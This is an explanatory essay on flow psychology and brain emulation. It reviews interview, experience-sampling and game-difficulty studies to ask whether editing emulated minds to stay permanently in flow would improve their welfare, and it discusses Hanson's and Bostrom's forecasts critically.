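# Permanent flow as an edit to emulated minds: would it raise their welfare?

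## Flow, brain emulations and the proposal to make flow permanent

Flow is a state of intense absorption in a task, with little self-consciousness, that people experience as rewarding in itself. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi described it in his 1975 book *Beyond Boredom and Anxiety*, after he and his students interviewed climbers, chess players, artists and others who put great effort into activities that often paid them nothing. Some writers on the future of work have since connected flow with brain emulation, a technology that does not yet exist and that would run a particular person's brain as software. Emulated workers might have to work nearly all the time, and if something kept them in flow, the hard work might also be good for them. A permanent-flow edit is any change to an emulation, its copies or its tasks meant to keep it in flow for all or nearly all of its running time.

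### Where the idea of flow came from

Csikszentmihalyi (2004), in *Flow*, a memoir of his research for the website Edge, traced the idea to the chess he played as a ten-year-old in 1944–45. For hours at a time, chess made him forget the war that was destroying the world he knew. He noticed that the good games were against opponents near his own level, because games against very good players were not much fun and his mind wandered against bad ones. A few years later, rock climbing in the Dolomites gave him the same total concentration. As a doctoral student in Chicago in 1963, he spent hundreds of hours watching artists at work and interviewing them. According to Cooper (2021), in *The Man Who Found the Flow*, he was struck most by how completely the painting absorbed them.

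The theory grew out of a seminar on adult play, in which each student reported on one kind, from poker to car racing. Csikszentmihalyi's graduate students then studied dancers, rock climbers and later surgeons, who talked about operating much as musicians talked about making music. He concluded that the good feeling came from a kind of experience all these activities shared, rather than from play itself. People wanted to repeat this experience even when it brought them no other benefit.

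The surgeons are the encouraging example for anyone who hopes emulated workers could live in flow, because their flow came from skilled, paid work with a great deal at stake. But they had chosen surgery, as the climbers had chosen climbing, and they went home after operating.

### Three conditions and six features

Csikszentmihalyi's early work listed up to nine characteristics of flow. Later researchers split the list into three preconditions and six components of the experience itself, a division described in *A Scoping Review of Flow Research* (Peifer, Wolters and colleagues, 2022), which covers 252 studies.

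The three conditions for flow concern the task as the person perceives it. The best known is the challenge-skill balance, the match between how hard the task seems and how able the person feels. In Csikszentmihalyi's first model, a match at any level was enough. Later versions require both challenge and skill to be high, which excludes an easy job done by someone with little skill. The other two are clear goals and immediate feedback, which lets the person tell how the task is going and adjust. A climber, for example, can see the next hold to reach for and can feel at once whether their hand stays on it or slips.

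The six features describe how flow feels. The person concentrates fully on the task. Action and awareness merge, so that a climber, for example, no longer watches herself climb. The person feels in control and loses self-consciousness, and time seems to pass faster or slower than usual. Finally, the activity is autotelic (from the Greek for "self" and "goal"), meaning that it feels worth doing for its own sake.

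The two lists overlap somewhat. Peifer and colleagues put the sense of control among the features, but they also cite a meta-analysis that treats it as a condition, alongside clear goals and the challenge-skill balance. Abuhamdeh (2020) points out in *Investigating the “Flow” Experience* that Csikszentmihalyi put conditions and features under one heading in 1975 and began to separate them consistently only around 2000. Researchers still disagree about how to measure flow, and some count any moment of high challenge and high skill as flow.

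With human workers, the difference between the experience of flow and the conditions that normally produce it is mostly a problem for psychologists, because an employer can only supply good conditions and hope that the experience follows. Someone who could edit the state of a brain directly could try to produce the absorption and the reward while the task stayed dull, or make an easy task seem hard. Whether the result would still be flow, and would still feel good, depends on whether the experience can exist without its usual conditions. A study that defines flow by those conditions cannot help answer that question, because it counts an experience as flow only when the conditions are present.

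Making flow permanent raises a further difficulty, because everything Csikszentmihalyi learned about flow came from people who had entered the state, left it and then talked about it. In the preface to the 1975 book, which Abuhamdeh quotes, he wrote that flow happens on "rare occasions" and afterwards stands as "a landmark in memory".

### What an emulation is

An emulation is a computer simulation of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, works out the economics of a society of emulations, which he calls "ems". Hanson's recipe for making one is to record how the cells of somebody's brain connect, build a software model wired in the same way, and run it on fast hardware.

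The computer runs the model by repeatedly calculating each simulated neuron's next state from its present state and inputs, while a virtual body and surroundings supply sights and sounds. At any instant the whole mind is a very large set of numbers, so an operator can save it, pause it, restart it a year later, or start the same file on a thousand machines at once. The copies begin identical and become different as they have different experiences. In Hanson's example, a worker learns a job once and the owner then copies that worker a million times.

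Editing an emulation means changing some of its numbers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, expects mood to be easy to edit through "the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery". Finer edits could be much harder, because an engineer might copy a brain faithfully without understanding how it works. In an exchange prompted by the economist Bryan Caplan's hostile review of Hanson's book for Econlib (2016), a reader, Tom West, suggested that owners could keep the intellect and remove the self-awareness, and so never have to worry about motivating anybody. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a self-awareness part that could be removed while leaving the rest working. West agreed that this was true now, but could not imagine people achieving emulation without learning vastly more about every component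 of the brain, given an unlimited supply of minds to experiment on. They may disagree about timing. The first emulations could be nearly as hard to understand as living brains, and a few years of experiments on copies could change that, but the experiments would raise ethical problems that neither of them discussed.

As of late 2026, nobody has emulated a human brain. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium, an international group of neuroscientists, published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain. That brain has about 140,000 neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a human brain, and a wiring diagram alone does not specify how every cell behaves. In 2016 Hanson guessed that emulations would become cheap "within perhaps a century".

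### Why an emulation's working life might be a good one

Hanson bases his forecast on how easily emulations can be copied. Factories could make them as fast as they can build the computers to run them, so the number of workers would grow very quickly and competition among them would push wages down. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he said wages would fall close to subsistence level and emulations would have to work most of the time.

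Hanson thinks the word "subsistence" misleads people here because it suggests hunger. To subsist, an emulation needs computing hardware, energy, cooling, structure and communication. Its virtual surroundings, however luxurious, would cost little compared with running the brain. In the passages that Caplan quotes, Hanson adds that emulations need not suffer pain, sickness or exhaustion, that automation would leave most jobs at least modestly challenging, and that poverty would not carry its usual low status where nearly everyone was poor. But emulations would have little free time. The first people whom anyone paid to scan would be both very productive and willing to work very hard, and Hanson expects them to take little more time off than they need to recover.

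On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson considered whether such lives would be worth living by looking at the workaholics he had known, many of them engineers. He judged their lives to be usually at least half as worth living as average ones, and often far more, and concluded that the arrival of emulations looked more glorious than horrifying. This is thin evidence, since it is one man's impression of his acquaintances, who were free to stop working. Workaholics are also not necessarily in flow, because people overwork from dread as well as from love of the job.

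*Does life flow towards flow?*, a post by another contributor to Overcoming Bias, looks for a firmer reason for optimism. It points out that loving their work is not enough to get people copied, because buyers of labour pay for output. Workaholics will take over only if they also happen to be "the best employees money can buy". The optimist therefore needs a reason why enjoyment and output should go together, and the post takes one from Csikszentmihalyi, who holds that people are most productive and most satisfied when they are totally absorbed in a clear, challenging task they can complete. Some people enter this state far more readily than others, a tendency psychologists call flow proneness. If those people also make ideal employees, as Csikszentmihalyi's book suggests, then owners who care only about output will copy them, and minds that love their work will soon do most of the work.

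The link between enjoyment and output would not have to be strong for this to happen, because the selection would be so severe. Suppose, for illustration, that productivity and flow proneness are jointly normally distributed with a correlation *r* of 0.3. A worker whose productivity is *z* standard deviations above average will have an expected flow proneness *r* × *z* standard deviations above average. For the most productive person in about 30,000, *z* is 4, so expected flow proneness is 1.2 standard deviations above average, higher than that of about 88% of people. If *r* is zero, the same selection does not raise enjoyment, and in a line of work where *r* is negative, it lowers enjoyment. The calculation also applies only to unedited emulations. Once owners can edit, they can search for productive minds of a kind that no human population contains, and they can infer little about what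 they will find from a correlation among humans.

The post acknowledges this danger. In the long run, once selection has stripped out what is left of humanity, the creatures that do the available work best might find life unpleasant. The post's reason for hope is that humans evolved the capacity for flow in tasks that suit them, and it says there would be more hope if flow turned out to be common among hunter-gatherers or present in other species. As a sign of flow in animals, one commenter cited the visible joy of a dog chasing and searching in the yard, which is suggestive but little more. *Animals in flow*, by Hintze and Yee, proposes studying the question scientifically. But even firm evidence of flow in animals would show only what natural selection has favoured so far. Bostrom makes a similar point about happiness in general, that dispositions which served hunter-gatherers on the savanna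 may not serve modified emulations in a virtual economy.

### Objections from the comments, and some replies

One commenter on the Overcoming Bias post thought that flow and distress exclude each other, and that for a human-like mind a life near subsistence probably means distress. Another distinguished distress from eustress, which is stress that can feel good. A third was most likely to get into flow during a squash tournament or a mathematics test, and much less likely to during training or homework. This commenter concluded that flow arises in the same high-pressure situations as distress and is the better of the two outcomes. That seems right and fits the climbers, but it does not cover the people who lose. Some competitors must lose, and as a further commenter observed, nobody adjusts the difficulty of a subsistence economy to each competitor's skill.

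How harsh the pressure would be depends partly on how far above subsistence emulations would live. In a comment under Bayesian Investor's (2016) review of Hanson's book, someone who appears to be Hanson guesses that a typical emulation would live about 10% above it. The reviewer thought most emulations in the scenario were comfortable enough that charity towards them seemed misplaced. Caplan was less optimistic and asked why owners would not motivate their workers with the threat of pain. Hanson had already argued in his book that employers in advanced industries almost never use pain today, which suggests that it works badly. Caplan replied that they avoid it because free workers would quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit, feared execution and built the bomb. His example shows that first-rate technical work is possible under terror, which weakens the idea that owners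 would need their workers to be happy, though it does not show that fear produces better work than absorption does.

Another worry is that there may be too few suitable jobs. The post's writer already grants that most work today does not meet the conditions for flow. The commenter who had raised the problem of distress added that in a crowded economy, workers would quickly take the jobs that match their skills and give good feedback, and most emulations would have to live off the rest. Another commenter supposed that simpler algorithms might take over the boring jobs, and Hanson likewise expects automation to leave the challenging ones. Neither is a reason to expect the remaining work to fall between too easy and too hard, or to show results quickly. People can do demanding work for months without any sign of whether it is going well.

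The same commenter did see one mitigating factor. If emulations can decide whether to be copied, minds that expect their copies to be happy will agree more often, and the population will shift towards them. This effect depends on the emulations making that decision, but in Bostrom's version of the scenario the owners of capital make it.

The deepest objection is that selection may favour minds that work well and enjoy nothing. A commenter wrote that some mutant emulation might thrive and multiply in whatever conditions the future brings, but that calling its state "flow" could stretch the word too far, since it might have no emotions, or emotions quite unlike ours. Another reader added that the workers might not be conscious at all. Bostrom takes both possibilities seriously and suggests how enjoyment could disappear. People may be as cheerful as they are because cheerfulness once signalled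 good health and good standing to the rest of the group. If so, human brains are happier than efficiency requires, and an owner who had no use for the signal would reduce the happiness. Joyful workers might also be prone to flights of fancy, so an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes might be more productive in most jobs. He claims only that nobody knows this to be false, and he allows that the most productive state may turn out to be "joyful eagerness", in which case the emulations would live in something like paradise.

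One commenter on the post conjectured, as a possible answer, that every mammalian brain needs something like flow to direct its attention while it solves problems. If so, an owner who removed the enjoyment would also damage the work, at least while the worker's brain remained recognisably mammalian. The economic argument depends most on this conjecture, because without some such link between feeling and function an owner could keep the output and remove the pleasure. Caplan expects owners to select for docility, meaning humble people content to serve without complaint. His prediction doesn't depend on that link, and a docile worker need not be absorbed in the work.

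### Five ways to build the edit

The post is about which minds would spread through selection if nobody intended a particular result. But if an emulation's feelings are "a matter of choice", as Bostrom observes, someone could design flow deliberately. An owner might want it to increase output, and a legislator or the emulation itself might want it to improve welfare. Bostrom warns that even a workforce that was always pleased could be objectionable on other moral grounds, though he thinks any plausible assessment would count how the workers feel as one important factor.

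Commenters on the post had already sketched two designs. One was to store copies of an emulation in many different states, find out which did the best work, and boot that copy at the start of every shift. If the best copy was one saved just after a holiday, the worker would start every shift in that state. The other was to adjust the simulated brain chemistry so that the worker felt rested each time. Hanson wrote under Caplan's review that owners might not want to reset their workers so often, because in many jobs people learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. Counting the alternatives that the theory of flow suggests, a permanent-flow edit could take five forms.

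- **Task tuning** leaves the mind alone and adjusts its work so that flow continues.
- **An appraisal edit** changes how hard, uncertain or important a task seems to the mind, whatever the task is really like.
- **A state clamp** holds the brain activity that accompanies flow at a fixed level.
- **A trait edit** raises flow proneness and leaves moment-to-moment experience free to vary.
- **A snapshot restart** repeatedly runs copies from one saved state in which the mind is in flow or ready for it.

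## Interviews and daily sampling: how good flow feels

Making flow permanent would help an emulated worker only if being absorbed in work feels good. Psychologists have gathered most of their evidence on this through long interviews about people's best experiences or short questionnaires given at random moments in an ordinary week.

### What people told the interviewers

Csikszentmihalyi began a larger round of interviews after he returned to the University of Chicago as a professor in 1970. According to Claremont Graduate University (2000), he paid for them with a government grant to research work satisfaction. In his 1990 book, also called *Flow*, he writes that his first studies covered a few hundred experts. He and colleagues abroad later interviewed thousands more people, including Navajo shepherds, farmers in the Italian Alps, old women from Korea and assembly-line workers in Chicago.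 He reports that they all described their best moments in essentially the same words. If so, the reward does not depend on wealth or on one culture, which gives some hope of finding it in workers of every kind.

The surgeons in the early studies said they enjoyed their work because they knew exactly what they had to do, such as cut out a tumour or set a bone, and could see throughout the operation whether it was going well. One compared the pleasure to that of carpentry, and many found it exhilarating to belong to a team that worked smoothly. But Csikszentmihalyi also describes surgeons who hated the job or found it unbearably boring, and a welder named Joe who enjoyed tasks that most people would find dull. He concluded that satisfaction depends on the worker as well as the job. Some people have what he calls an autotelic personality, which lets them find challenges and set themselves goals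 almost anywhere. This suggests that task tuning would fail with some emulated minds and that others would hardly need it.

Even rote jobs can absorb people. *Simplicity and predictability* reports interviews with 17 people who did repetitive transactional work and described a calm, "relaxing" kind of flow. They had added much of the challenge themselves by making up games, racing colleagues or their own earlier pace, and entering data in time to music. An owner who wanted an emulation to feel this kind of flow might have to leave it some freedom over how it did the job.

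Csikszentmihalyi's interviews can't show how often absorption is enjoyable, because he set out to learn how people felt when they most enjoyed themselves. They can establish that intense enjoyment usually involves absorption, but the case for the permanent-flow edit depends on the converse, that absorption usually brings enjoyment. People asked about their best moments will say little about the times when they were absorbed and miserable.

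### Paging people at random moments

Experience sampling, a method that Csikszentmihalyi's team developed, avoids much of this selection. People wore a pager for a week, and it went off at random about eight times a day. Each time, they wrote down what they were doing and how they felt, so dull moments were as likely to be recorded as good ones.

In *Optimal experience in work and leisure*, Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre (1989) used daily sampling to compare how much people's feelings depend on whether they are in flow and on whether they are at work or at leisure. They counted people as in flow whenever challenge and skill were both high. Flow mattered more than being at work or at leisure for every measure of experience except relaxation and motivation. The great majority of flow occurred during work.

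Accounts of the study differ on its size. The abstract gives 78 workers, while *The paradox of work* (2025), a post on a leadership blog, gives 107 people from five large Chicago companies who completed it. In his book, Csikszentmihalyi describes what seems to be the same project, with "over a hundred" workers and more than 4,800 responses, about 44 from each person, which implies roughly 109 people. Perhaps the paper covers only some of those who finished the week, but this is a guess. The safer figure for the paper is 78. The percentages that follow come from the book, so they may describe the larger group.

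People were in flow in 54% of the moments when they were working and in 18% of their leisure moments. Challenge and skill were both below average, which Csikszentmihalyi calls apathy, in 52% of leisure moments and 16% of working moments. Managers and supervisors were in flow for 64% of their working moments, clerical workers for 51% and blue-collar workers for 47%. All three groups had far more flow at work than in their free time. But these people worked for only about three quarters of their time on the job and spent the rest daydreaming, gossiping or on personal business. Even the managers had frequent breaks of a kind that a permanent-flow edit would remove.

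In flow, people felt happier, more cheerful, stronger, more active, more creative and more satisfied, and they concentrated better. The pattern was much the same for every kind of worker, and people who spent more of the week in flow had better weeks overall. This is the best evidence for the edit, because these were people in ordinary jobs who felt better when the work stretched them. But it is a correlation, and someone who already feels cheerful and strong may rate their own skill more highly and take on harder things. A week is also too short to show whether flow protects people from later illness, which takes twin and registry studies.

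### The paradox of work

At each signal, people also rated how much they wished they were doing something else, and these ratings followed a very different pattern. People wished it much more at work than at leisure, whether or not they were in flow. Psychologists call this the paradox of work, because people are in flow more often at work than in their free time.

Csikszentmihalyi explains the paradox by saying that people ignore their own experience and go by a cultural stereotype of work as a burden. He adds that they resent spending attention on somebody else's goals, though studies of choice are needed to show whether obligation is really a cause. He also considers an explanation that matters more for permanent flow, that people enjoy high levels of challenge but cannot stand them all the time and need to recover. He rejects it because of the farmers of Pont Trentaz, in the Alps, who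 work harder and longer than the average American, do not wish to be doing something else, and fill their free time with demanding activities. Their example shows that people can enjoy a great deal of challenge when their lives suit them. But it provides little evidence about flow that never stops, because the farmers had free time and spent it on something other than farming.

How much the paradox counts against the edit depends on what makes a life go well. The pager reports support keeping people at work if a good life means feeling good, but support letting them go home if it means getting what one wants.

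### Measuring flow directly

Engeser and Baumann (2014), in *Fluctuation of Flow and Affect in Everyday Life*, suspected that the paradox came partly from the 1989 study's measures. Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre had inferred flow from challenge and skill, but someone facing a hard task may understandably want to do something else. When asked about doing something else, people may also have thought of a favourite hobby or a date rather than an average evening. Engeser and Baumann cite Schallberger and Pfister, who pointed out that the 1989 results showed no difference between work and leisure in positive affect or satisfaction. People had felt stronger and more concentrated at work, and more relaxed in their free time. This is hard to reconcile with the statement in Csikszentmihalyi's book that people feel happier on the job.

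Engeser and Baumann signalled 100 employees seven times a day for a week and collected 4,504 complete reports, 92% of the possible total. Sixty-nine of the employees were women, and few were manual workers. The researchers measured flow with ten questions about how absorbed people were and how smoothly the activity was going. None of the questions asked about enjoyment, so the researchers could measure feelings separately and see how closely they correlated with flow. They also divided leisure into active kinds, such as sport, reading, music and seeing friends, and passive kinds, such as watching television or lying on the sofa.

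The table gives their average scores on a scale from 1 to 7. "Energy" stands for what they call positive activation (feeling energetic, wide awake and motivated), and "stress" for negative activation (feeling stressed, nervous or worried). The last two rows are subcategories of active leisure and work.

| Activity | Flow | Happiness | Energy | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 5.28 | 4.92 | 4.97 | 3.01 |
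| Active leisure | 5.20 | 5.45 | 4.88 | 2.45 |
| Passive leisure | 4.33 | 5.24 | 3.66 | 2.34 |
| Obligations, such as housework and travel | 4.71 | 4.97 | 4.40 | 2.91 |
| Creative hobbies | 5.72 | 5.68 | 4.52 | 2.25 |
| Routine work | 5.01 | 4.75 | 4.61 | 2.96 |

Work had the most flow and the least happiness of the four broad kinds of activity. The difference in flow between work and active leisure was very small, though statistically significant. Peifer and colleagues also conclude that flow is generally higher at work than in either kind of leisure. The low happiness at work makes the paradox much less puzzling, because people who wanted to go home were right to expect to feel happier and less stressed there. People were more absorbed in creative hobbies such as painting, gardening and making music than in any kind of work, and they were happiest during these hobbies.

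Flow was linked to happiness, but only modestly. Across each person's moments, flow had a correlation of 0.59 with energy, 0.31 with happiness and −0.19 with stress. A correlation of 0.31 means that changes in flow and happiness share only about 10% of their variance.

From the variances that Engeser and Baumann report, a person's happiness typically moved about 0.8 points above or below that person's own average. If an edit held a worker's flow two standard deviations above the worker's normal level, and if flow causes the extra happiness and continues to do so, a rough estimate of the gain is 0.31 × 2 × 0.8, or about half a point on the seven-point scale. That is worth having, but it is about what the worker would gain by switching from work to active leisure, for as long as the leisure lasted.

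Engeser and Baumann also had people rate the stakes of each task: whether something important depended on it, whether they must avoid mistakes and whether they were worried about failing. Work scored 3.07 on this measure and active leisure 1.73. Once the researchers took the stakes into account, work no longer had significantly more flow than active leisure. Across all activities, higher stakes went with more flow and less happiness. At work, they went with more flow but no difference in happiness. An appraisal edit that made a dull job seem important might therefore deepen the worker's absorption without making the worker any happier. However, this part of the study was exploratory, and the researchers did not change the stakes experimentally.

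### What the studies count as flow

Abuhamdeh reviewed 42 recent studies and found 24 ways of measuring flow, and 17 of the studies left out enjoyment. Researchers who include enjoyment in the flow score can't test whether flow is enjoyable, because they have already assumed it is. Those who leave it out, as Engeser and Baumann did, can test this, but Abuhamdeh would call what they measure "task involvement", which is absorption in a task whether or not the person enjoys it.

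In *On the conceptualization and measurement of flow*, Moneta cites colleagues who find strong agreement about the definition of flow, which has changed little since 1975, and some disagreement about how to measure it. But *Against the Flow* (2026), an article in *Emotion Review*, still finds conflicting conceptions of flow in use. Disagreement about measurement alone would be a serious problem for the edit, because an engineer would have to choose a measure of flow to maximise, and a mind could score highly on many existing measures without enjoying anything.

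The figure of 54% at work is also weak because it comes from the quadrant method, which counts a moment as flow when someone rates both challenge and skill above their own average for the week. If the two ratings were unrelated and spread evenly around the average, a quarter of all moments would qualify by arithmetic alone. If they are jointly normally distributed with a correlation of *r*, the share is 1/4 + arcsin(*r*)/2π. This is exactly one third when *r* is 0.5, and Csikszentmihalyi reports 33% for the week as a whole. Someone whose entire life was dreary could get the same score. The comparison between work and leisure still shows where people meet their harder tasks, but we can learn almost nothing from the overall percentage about how good their lives are.

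Abuhamdeh objects that a method that counts a quarter or more of daily life as flow no longer measures the rare experience Csikszentmihalyi first described. Csikszentmihalyi concedes that the method is "rather liberal" and writes that if he counted only the highest levels of challenge and skill, perhaps fewer than 1% of the responses would qualify. That would be fewer than 50 of about 4,800 responses, or less than one for every two people in the study. So the evidence of good moods comes mainly from fairly demanding parts of an ordinary day, while the edit is meant to make the rare, intense experience permanent.

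The quadrant method cannot describe permanent flow, because it counts people as in flow only when challenge and skill are both above their own average, and nobody can be above their own average all the time. An emulation that worked at a constant level of challenge and skill, however high, would never count as being in flow.

Abuhamdeh prefers a simpler approach, in which researchers show people a description of flow and ask whether they have ever experienced it. This keeps to Csikszentmihalyi's idea of flow as a rare and enjoyable state. But the approach relies on memory, and only one of the 42 studies used it.

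### Does flow feel good at the time?

Csikszentmihalyi wrote that the best moments "are not necessarily pleasant at the time they occur". His example is a swimmer whose muscles ached and lungs felt ready to explode during his most memorable race. In another passage, which Abuhamdeh quotes, he writes that people may not find flow particularly pleasant while it lasts, and only afterwards decide that it was fun.

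Martin Seligman, one of the founders of positive psychology, goes further. In passages that Abuhamdeh quotes, he writes that at the heart of flow is "the absence of emotion, of any kind of consciousness". He argues that such intense concentration uses up all the mental resources that thought and feeling need. If he is right, a mind in permanent flow would do excellent work without feeling anything about it.

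Abuhamdeh answers that emotions do not need much attention. According to the most widely held theories, an emotion begins when a person appraises a situation as, for instance, promising or threatening, and people usually make these appraisals automatically. Practice makes them more automatic, and the people who most often reach flow tend to be highly practised. He also thinks that researchers have confused having an emotion with noticing it. People in flow lose self-awareness, which they would need to recognise and name a feeling but not to have one. Babies under seven months old, for example, have a wide range of emotions before they have any sense of self.

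Abuhamdeh attributes Csikszentmihalyi's own remarks to an unusual use of the word "pleasure", which Csikszentmihalyi reserves for satisfying bodily needs such as hunger and tiredness. By that definition, an artist who paints all night without food or sleep has no pleasure, though she may be enjoying herself enormously. In a later chapter, *On the relationship between flow and enjoyment*, Abuhamdeh adds that people mistakenly expect the enjoyment in flow to be of the "happy-smiley" type.

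Abuhamdeh makes the stronger argument. He shows that a person can feel something during flow and that Seligman's reason for denying it is poor, but he does not show how much people actually feel. His proposal to reserve the word "flow" for highly enjoyable experiences only defines the word. An engineer could still build a mind that was completely absorbed and enjoyed nothing.

Pager studies record feelings at the moment of the signal, but they don't settle how much people feel during flow, because a person has to stop working to fill in the questionnaire. Even the quickest report describes a state the person has just left. *Capturing Flow Experiences in Everyday Life* (Bartholomeyczik, Knierim and colleagues, 2024) points out that frequent signals may also interrupt the flow that researchers want to measure. The paper cites earlier findings that people feel in control during flow in both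 productive activities and leisure, but have a stronger sense in leisure of doing the activity for its own sake. Flow may therefore be less rewarding at work, which is where the owners of emulations would want it.

### Looking back on flow

Psychologists have good general reasons to distrust people's memories of their feelings. As Bartholomeyczik and colleagues explain, people looking back give the most weight to the most significant moments, and as the details fade, they fill the gaps with general beliefs about how such things usually feel. The swimmer may remember the finish and forget how much his lungs hurt. But general beliefs can also make a memory worse, as when someone who thinks of work as a burden remembers an absorbing afternoon at the office as duller than it was.

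Bartholomeyczik and colleagues compared immediate reports with recalled ones in 38 people, nearly all of them students. Depending on the condition, participants answered ten questionnaires a day about how they felt at that moment or five a day about the previous two hours. The two methods gave different estimates of how often people were in flow, but their estimates of its intensity did not detectably differ. Over two hours, people did not seem to remember their absorption as deeper than it was. But the questions did not cover enjoyment, and climbers and surgeons had been retelling and refining their stories for years. The belief that people remember flow as better than it was therefore rests mostly on Csikszentmihalyi's remarks and on general research about memory. A direct test would have the same people rate their enjoyment of the same episodes at the time and again months later.

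The good feeling may instead come soon after flow, as relief or satisfaction. Engeser and Baumann expected people who had been in flow at work to be happier at the next signal. Earlier flow did go with later happiness, but the connection disappeared once they controlled for the person's happiness at the earlier signal and flow at the later one. This doesn't support the idea that an absorbing day at work makes people happier in the evening. They may have missed a short afterglow, though, because the signals came about two hours apart and they recorded only 85 moves from work to active leisure and 45 to passive leisure.

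How much permanent flow would improve a mind's welfare depends a good deal on when the enjoyment comes. A person can enjoy a climb while climbing, and again at the top or years later. Permanent flow would leave only the enjoyment during the climb. If that is as strong as Abuhamdeh thinks, the mind would lose the later enjoyment but gain so many enjoyable hours that it might be much better off. If most of the enjoyment comes afterwards, the swimmer would still have aching muscles but would lose his reason for being glad of the race. Csikszentmihalyi also writes that in the long run such experiences add up to a sense of mastery, of having helped to decide what one's life contains. A mind would probably have to stop work now and then to reflect on its life in that way.

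It would be hard to find out which of these was true of a particular emulation, because asking it would interrupt its flow. An operator could copy the emulation and question the copy while the original went on working, but the copy would have to leave flow to answer. If it said that the work had been wonderful, that might reflect the pleasure of having just stopped, which the original would never feel.

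## Experiments on challenge and uncertainty

Interviews and pager studies found that people were often absorbed when a task challenged them, but could not show that the challenge caused the absorption. The cause matters for the permanent-flow edit. If flow needs real challenge, an owner would have to keep finding harder work as an emulation became more skilled, but if a mind only has to feel unsure how its work will turn out, the owner could edit its beliefs instead. Experimenters have tried to identify the cause by changing the difficulty of a task, or the odds of success, and measuring people's absorption and enjoyment.

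### How closely balance goes with flow

In a 2015 meta-analysis, Fong and colleagues pooled 28 studies of the challenge-skill balance and found that it correlated moderately with flow. Its correlation with intrinsic motivation (wanting to do something for its own sake) was weaker, at about 0.24, so the two share less than 6% of their variance. Balance still compared well with the other proposed conditions for flow.

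The correlations were weaker at work and in education, in individualistic cultures, in studies that used experience sampling, and when people rated a particular experience rather than their general tendency. An owner of emulations would want balance to produce flow from moment to moment at work, which is roughly where the evidence that it does so is weakest.

Even the moderate correlation may be an overestimate. Cutting, Deterding and colleagues (2023), in *Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment*, point out that all 28 studies relied on people's own ratings, and that some researchers take the balance score from the same questionnaire as the flow score. One popular flow questionnaire, which Lee-Shi and Ley (2022) examine in *A critique of the Dispositional Flow Scale-2 (DFS-2) and Flow State Scale-2*, has nine parts, one of which is about balance. Even if the nine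 parts were uncorrelated and varied equally, each would have a correlation of 1/√9, or about 0.33, with the total, because it is included in the total.

Another weakness of balance ratings is that people may call a difficulty level "right" because they are enjoying themselves. Cutting and colleagues ask who would ever say a task was too hard and also more enjoyable than a balanced one.

*Modelling the Balance Axiom in Flow Theory* (Rosas, Padilla-Zea and Burgos, 2025) cites a study by Shin that found a correlation of only 0.206 between flow and the balance between challenge and skill. It also reports preliminary support for the importance of balance, based on the heart rates of 56 pupils in robotics and design lessons. But one of the researchers taught every class, and the classes compared came from different school years, so this is weak evidence.

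### Making a game too easy or too hard

An experimenter who sets the difficulty does not have to rely on people's ratings of it. Cutting and colleagues built a board game, *Explorers vs Owls*, in which a player and a computer take turns moving pieces across hexagonal tiles to collect coins. Each tile turns to lava when a piece leaves it, so the board shrinks until nobody can move. The computer chose moves likely to end the game with a particular difference in score. It tried to lose by 15 coins in the easy version, draw in the balanced version, and win by 15 in the hard version. Because the computer adjusted to each opponent, beginners and experts who played the same version got similar results.

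The researchers analysed data from 311 people, who each played a practice game and two full games. Everyone who played the easy version won, and 94% of those who played the hard version lost. Yet average enjoyment did not differ significantly between the easy version (39.3), the balanced one (38.2) and the hard one (37.5). After the researchers told people they had earned their payment, 20% of the easy group, 29% of the balanced group and 30% of the hard group chose to play again, and these differences were not significant either.

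If enjoyment depended strongly on balance, losing nearly every time should have spoiled the game. Cutting and colleagues suggest that the game may have been too unfamiliar and too short for that, since people played for only about seven minutes. They also did not measure flow or make sure that challenge and skill were both high, as later versions of flow theory require. So their result is better evidence that balance matters little for enjoyment than that it matters little for absorption.

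It also seems unlikely that they simply chose the wrong point of balance. In *Objective difficulty-skill balance impacts perceived balance but not behaviour*, Deterding and Cutting (2023) had 309 people play five matches of a similar game. Players found the version in which the computer aimed for a draw the most balanced, but balance did not change their behaviour or consistently improve their experience. Deterding and Cutting also complain that flow theory is too vague to test severely, because it never specifies what ratio of difficulty to skill counts as balanced.

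Other evidence does favour moderate difficulty. According to *Inverted U-Shaped Curvilinear Relationship between Challenge and One's Intrinsic Motivation*, Abuhamdeh and colleagues found that people enjoyed a close game more than one they won by a wide margin. In *Leveling up fun*, Brändle, Wu and Schulz (2025) analysed nearly 1.8 million votes on player-made levels in the puzzle game Robozzle, the racing game Trackmania, and the running and jumping game Super Mario Maker. In all three, players preferred levels of intermediate difficulty.

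For Robozzle, however, the researchers had to use players' own ratings of difficulty, and for Trackmania they used labels chosen by the levels' makers. Super Mario Maker was the only game for which they could measure difficulty by the share of players who failed to finish. Its players also liked very easy levels, perhaps because they enjoyed succeeding. They gave the best ratings to levels that were about as hard as the label led them to expect. This is a small reason for caution about the appraisal edit, because if people dislike a mismatch between how hard a task looks and how hard it is, making easy work look hard could make it less enjoyable.

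Lu, van der Linden and Bakker (2025), in *Disentangling the effects of task difficulty and effort on flow experience*, tested something like an appraisal edit on a small scale. Their 37 students judged whether pairs of images made of black and grey squares were identical. The easy images had 4 squares, the intermediate ones 64 and the difficult ones 196. Half of the pairs differed, but before some blocks the researchers told the students to expect differences in 80% of them. The students reported fairly high flow overall, averaging 6.1 out of 10. When they had the correct expectation, flow was slightly higher at intermediate difficulty, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The false expectation made no significant difference to flow, though in an exploratory analysis it made the students search very slightly longer on the harder images. An experiment this small could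 easily miss a modest effect, but it gives no evidence that raising people's expectations of finding something makes a dull task absorbing.

Cheering a worker up may not help either. In *When feeling positive is being “in the zone”*, Fung and Jackson report two game experiments, with 144 and 338 students. When the difficulty suited the player, feeling good at one point predicted less flow later. They advise game designers to be careful with anything that lifts players' moods. The result is only a correlation, but it suggests that an owner who adds pleasure to an absorbing task might make it less absorbing.

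### When an imbalance works better

Some people seem to prefer a mismatch between challenge and skill. Lee-Shi and Ley describe research by Løvoll and Vittersø on students who had been on a ski trip. A perfect balance could bore these students, and flow was stronger when a high challenge was somewhat above or below their skill. Skiers choose their sport and often their slope, so the finding may not apply to office work, but an engineer still could not assume that one setting is ideal for every mind.

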